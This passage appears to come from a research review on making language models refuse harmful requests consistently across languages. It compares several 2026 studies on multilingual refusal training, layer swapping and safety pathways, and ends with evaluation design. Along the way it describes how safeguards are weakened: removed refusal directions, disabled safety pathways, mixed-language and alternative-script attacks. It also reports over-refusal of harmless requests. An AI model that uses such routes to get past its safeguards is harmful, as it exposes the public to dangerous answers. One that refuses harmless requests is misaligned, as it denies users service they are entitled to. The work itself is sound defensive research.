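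The choice of languages is a bigger limitation, since the seven do not include Swahili, Yoruba or any other low-resource language, and models tend to refuse least reliably in these languages. Anthropic does test capability in them, and the same card gives an average of 94.0 per cent on a knowledge test in 42 languages, including Yoruba, Igbo and Chichewa. In Anthropic's *Multilingual support*, the capability scores of four models range from 97.4 to 99.5 per cent in German and from 87.0 to 98.5 per cent in Yoruba. The best model is almost as capable in Yoruba as in German, which should help it to recognise harmful requests but would also make any harmful answer more useful.

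### Refusal training in several languages

The obvious remedy is to train models to refuse in more languages. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani, 2026) presents a dataset for this in twelve European languages. It has more than 4,000 harmful requests per language, each with a refusal marked as the better answer and a harmful reply marked as the worse one.

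They started with two Llama 3.1 models that answered most harmful requests because other developers had removed their refusal direction. They then used DPO with different mixtures of languages to teach the models to refuse again. The table shows the attack success rate, the percentage of harmful requests that led to a harmful answer. The better-resourced group is English, German, Italian, French, Spanish and Portuguese, and the other group is Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian.

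| Version of the model | 8B, better-resourced | 8B, less-resourced | 70B, better-resourced | 70B, less-resourced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.0 | 18.5 | 1.6 | 4.4 |
| Refusal removed | 59.8 | 59.0 | 67.2 | 68.7 |
| Retrained in English only | 1.8 | 3.3 | 1.2 | 9.1 |
| Retrained in the better-resourced six | 2.6 | 3.9 | 0.6 | 5.2 |
| Retrained in all but English | 1.4 | 2.9 | 1.2 | 2.9 |
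| Retrained in all twelve | 1.1 | 6.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Krasnodębska and colleagues conclude that safety training in English alone is not enough, but only their results for the larger model support this. After English training, that model gave harmful answers to 19.8 per cent of harmful requests in Slovenian, compared with 1.5 per cent after training in all twelve languages. Some of the difference may come from the amount of data, since the full mixture had twelve times as many examples as the English set. In the smaller model, English training worked better than the full mixture in the less-resourced languages.

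The researchers also trained copies of the smaller model in one language each, which allows a fairer comparison. English training lowered the attack success rate in Slovenian by 56.1 points and Slovenian training lowered it by 56.6, a transfer ratio of 0.99. For Latvian, the ratio was 1.04. In the other direction, Latvian training lowered the rate in English by only 54% as much as English training did.

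These ratios probably overstate how well English training works. The original models had already learned to refuse in several languages, so the new training may have restored an existing mechanism instead of building one. The smaller model also often answered in the wrong language. English-only training cut the share of its answers in the user's language by nearly 40 per cent in German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian. A refusal in English counts as safe, but a user in Slovenia may not be able to read it. The larger model nearly always answered in the user's language.

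Some released models do this too. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b was the safest of the open models the researchers tested, with an attack success rate of at most 2 per cent, but it almost always refused in English, with the same sentence.

Krasnodębska and colleagues also report that refusal carries over better between related languages, such as Polish and Czech or Spanish and Portuguese, but their results only partly support this. After training in Polish or Slovak, the attack success rate in Czech was 5.6 or 4.6 per cent, lower than after training in Spanish (7.6) or Latvian (23.9). But it was lower still after training in English, German or French, at between 1.9 and 2.6 per cent. Lithuanian and Latvian are also related, yet training in either left a rate of 14 to 18 per cent in the other. How well the model knew the training language probably mattered at least as much as how closely the languages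 were related.

The training had little effect on general knowledge, with average scores on a multilingual knowledge test changing by no more than about 0.3 points. The smaller model did write less fluently and correctly in the less-resourced languages, where translating the request into English and the answer back worked better than answering directly. The main tests did not include harmless requests that sound dangerous, which is a notable gap because the better answer in every training example was a refusal.

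### Swapping layers between models

Training a general model on Korean instructions to make a Korean chatbot can weaken its refusal of harmful requests, even when the instructions are harmless. Shin and Hwang (2026), in *Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety*, try to repair this damage without further training. They take one copy of a model trained on 70,000 to 80,000 instructions in Korean, Bengali, Swahili or Telugu, and another copy trained on 2,000 safety examples in English, then build a third model from layers of both.

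To choose the layers, they measure how much each kind of training changed each layer, relative to the original size of its weights. They express this as a share of the change in all layers:

preference for the safety copy = layer's share of the change in the safety copy − layer's share of the change in the language copy

Suppose layer 15 accounts for 4 per cent of the change in the safety copy and 2.5 per cent in the Korean copy. The preference is the difference, 0.015. Because this is above 0.001, the new model uses layer 15 from the safety copy. If the preference were below −0.001, it would use the Korean copy's layer, and if it were between −0.001 and 0.001, it would average the two. Safety training tended to change the middle layers most, and language training the first and last layers, as one would expect if the middle layers are the most widely shared between languages. The pattern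 was less clear for Bengali and Swahili.

The method worked well in Korean but much less well in Swahili. On MultiJail, a multilingual set of harmful requests, the Korean copy of Llama 3.1 8B gave unsafe answers 57.9 per cent of the time, compared with 12.8 per cent for the combined model. In Swahili, the rate fell only from 58.5 to 48.8 per cent. With Qwen3-8B, the method did not lower the Swahili rate, which was 73.4 per cent before and 74.3 per cent after.

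Across the four languages, the combined Llama models gave unsafe answers 31.4 per cent of the time. The English safety copy alone did so 24.2 per cent of the time, so swapping is worthwhile only if the language training adds enough ability to make up for the extra unsafe answers. Here the gains over the safety copy were small, at 1.5 points on mathematics (50.2 per cent against 48.7) and 2 points on reading comprehension. The original model scored 51.5 per cent on mathematics, higher than both. The main experiments did not test whether the combined models refused more harmless requests.

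### Training only the shared safety pathways

Another approach is to change only the parts of a model that refusal depends on. In *Who Bridges Safety?*, Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026) look for connections between safety neurons, some of which work across languages. They link two neurons in adjacent layers if both tend to be active on harmful requests but not on harmless ones, or if altering one changes the other more than altering a random neuron would. These links form what they call safety pathways.

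The pathways that other languages share with English have a large effect on refusal. Disabling them in Qwen3-8B raised the attack success rate in languages other than English from 32.5 to 91.7 per cent on one test. Disabling the same number of random pathways hardly changed it.

The researchers then trained models on English refusals and their translations, but updated only the parameters in the English pathways, which made up 0.46 to 0.71 per cent of each model. On MultiJail, the success rate of attacks on Llama-3.1-8B fell from 37.8 to 5.7 per cent in Swahili and from 49.5 to 10.8 per cent in Bengali.

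The choice of pathways mattered more in Qwen3-8B than in Llama. Averaged over twelve languages, training the safety pathways lowered Llama's attack success rate on MultiJail from 31.9 to 5.0 per cent, but training random pathways of the same size lowered it to 9.0. Most of Llama's improvement therefore came from the training examples. In Qwen3-8B, training the safety pathways lowered the rate from 28.1 to 8.3 per cent, while training random pathways lowered it only to 26.9 and training the whole model to 24.5.

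The translated examples also helped. When Qwen3-8B was trained on only the English examples, MultiJail attacks succeeded 23.4 per cent of the time, nearly three times the rate with translations included. The paper gives two rates for Qwen before this training, 15.2 and 28.1 per cent, so it is unclear whether the English examples alone lowered the rate or raised it. In Gemma-2-9B, the English examples alone produced most of the improvement, lowering the rate from 12.3 to 3.9 per cent. With translations included, it fell to 2.3 per cent.

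Safety training may not need examples in every language. Miao and colleagues left out Bengali, Korean, Afrikaans, Hungarian and Nepali one at a time when training Gemma, and tested each model on the language left out of its training. The average attack success rate on MultiJail still fell from 10.1 to 3.9 per cent. But Gemma was already fairly safe, and the languages left out did not include Swahili.

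General ability hardly suffered. Scores on mathematics and general knowledge changed by no more than 1.2 points in Llama and Qwen, and mostly rose. On XSTest, which measures over-refusal using harmless requests that sound dangerous, refusals became rarer in Gemma and Llama but more than tripled in Qwen, from 1.6 to 5.6 per cent. Miao and colleagues nevertheless describe the rates as comparable to those of the original models.

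### Translating the reasoning in safety examples

Safety examples for reasoning models often include a chain of thought that explains why a request is harmful. If that explanation is always in English, a model may not learn to apply it when reasoning in Thai. Al Sahili (2026) tested this in *Multilingual Safety Alignment Is Not "Just Translate the Prompt"*, a small project for BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses. Al Sahili trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on about 1,000 safety examples and measured how often it responded safely in English, Thai, Spanish, French and Hindi.

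On one test, the average rate of safe responses was 37.4 per cent before training and 66.0 per cent after training in English. Training with translated requests and English reasoning raised it to 80.5 per cent, and translating both raised it to 82.6 per cent. On a second test, translating the reasoning added one point. Most of the benefit of translation therefore came from the requests, although Al Sahili recommends translating the reasoning. The experiment is preliminary because it covered a single small model, relied on an automatic judge and did not measure over-refusal or general ability.

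### Which differences should developers remove?

Developers can aim for equal accuracy in every language, but for values they first have to decide which differences are faults.

The case for consistent behavior across languages is strongest when a request could lead to grave harm. A poison recipe is as dangerous in Yoruba as in English, and anyone can translate a request, so a model protects the public only as well as it does in the language where its refusals are least reliable. People who speak that language also deserve the same protection as everyone else. Consistency matters for harmless requests too. If a model answers an English question about storing pesticides safely but refuses the same question in Swahili, Swahili speakers get worse service for no good reason.

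Applying a uniform standard can still require local knowledge. A model that should never incite violence has to recognise which insults and rumours incite it in a particular place. Lemofouet and colleagues cite research in which harmful statements changed meaning in translation. Some rules also differ between countries, and one test in their review uses harmful requests based on regional regulations.

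There is a stronger case for letting a model's manner vary between languages. For example, praise before criticism may be polite in one language but sound insincere in another. Anthropic is unsure whether the differences it measured in Claude's manner reflect such norms, or whether Claude is closer to its intended behaviour in some languages than in others and so serves some communities less well. Claude's constitution describes values such as warmth, caution and honesty but does not specify how they should vary between languages. Anthropic says that deciding this would require understanding and weighing the views of each language's speakers.

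A model's wording can reasonably vary between languages, but the information it gives should not. Suppose a business plan budgets for half the actual rent. Claude could mention the error after two compliments in Hindi and in the first sentence in Russian, and both users would learn what they needed to know. If the Hindi answer left out the error to be polite, that user could lose money. A model can also admit uncertainty more directly in one language than in another, but it should express the same degree of uncertainty about a medical answer in Indonesian as in Dutch.

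Contested moral views are a harder case. Models' opinions are already close to those of Americans and western Europeans, so opinions that were the same in every language would probably be close to theirs too. Egyptians could fairly ask why a company in California should decide what a model says in Arabic about duties to parents.

But a user's language doesn't reliably indicate what they believe. People speak Arabic in many countries, and a bilingual person might ask the same question in either language. The text available in a language may also reflect censorship more than its speakers' opinions, as the research on Chinese state media suggests. And a developer may have good reason not to want a model to repeat a majority view, such as a sexist one.

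The argument for local variation does not justify the differences models show now. Anthropic says Claude's values vary in ways the company did not deliberately choose, and asking a model survey questions in another language often does not bring its answers closer to the views of that language's speakers. A developer who wanted to respect local views could have the model, in every language, set out the main positions on a contested question and describe local law or custom when the user gives a location.

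### What would an adequate evaluation test?

Translated English prompts are useful for comparing languages because they keep the content nearly the same. An adequate evaluation would use them in every language that a product supports and publish separate results for each. It would count refusals of harmful and harmless requests, and check that the model understood the request and answered in the user's language, since a confused answer can be mistaken for a safe one.

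Native speakers would also need to write new requests about local dangers, because a test translated from English leaves out any danger its writers didn't think of. Lemofouet and colleagues describe a study in which gpt-oss-20b, answering in Hausa, recommended toxic local products as safe for people. The same model gave the fewest harmful answers in the tests by Krasnodębska and colleagues, which covered only European languages.

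Test requests should resemble the way people write. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from an industry body, lists plain translation, mixed languages and alternative scripts among the known causes of safety failures. Many Africans mix languages in everyday conversation, and a model that treated every mixed-language request as an attack would be useless to them, so a test needs harmless mixed-language requests as well as harmful ones.

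Automatic judges need checking in each language too. In one experiment, Shin and Hwang used two judges to measure how often the original Llama 3.1 8B gave unsafe answers on the Swahili part of MultiJail. One judge put the rate at 55.9 per cent and the other at 14.7. Miao and colleagues' judge put it at 37.8 per cent, though the two papers may have generated the answers differently. Shin and Hwang's judges matched human labels only 64 and 70 per cent of the time in Swahili, and even that check was imperfect because the people labelling the answers read them in Korean translation. A sample graded by people who read Swahili would show whether a remedy had made the model safer or only changed how the judge scored it.

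To test a model's manner and moral advice, evaluators could give it the same request in several languages and have bilingual readers compare the answers. They would record differences in politeness separately from differences in facts, warnings and recommendations. Developers would also need to repeat the whole evaluation in each language the model might reason in, and after any further training, even on harmless data, since the reasoning language and further training can both change how the model behaves.
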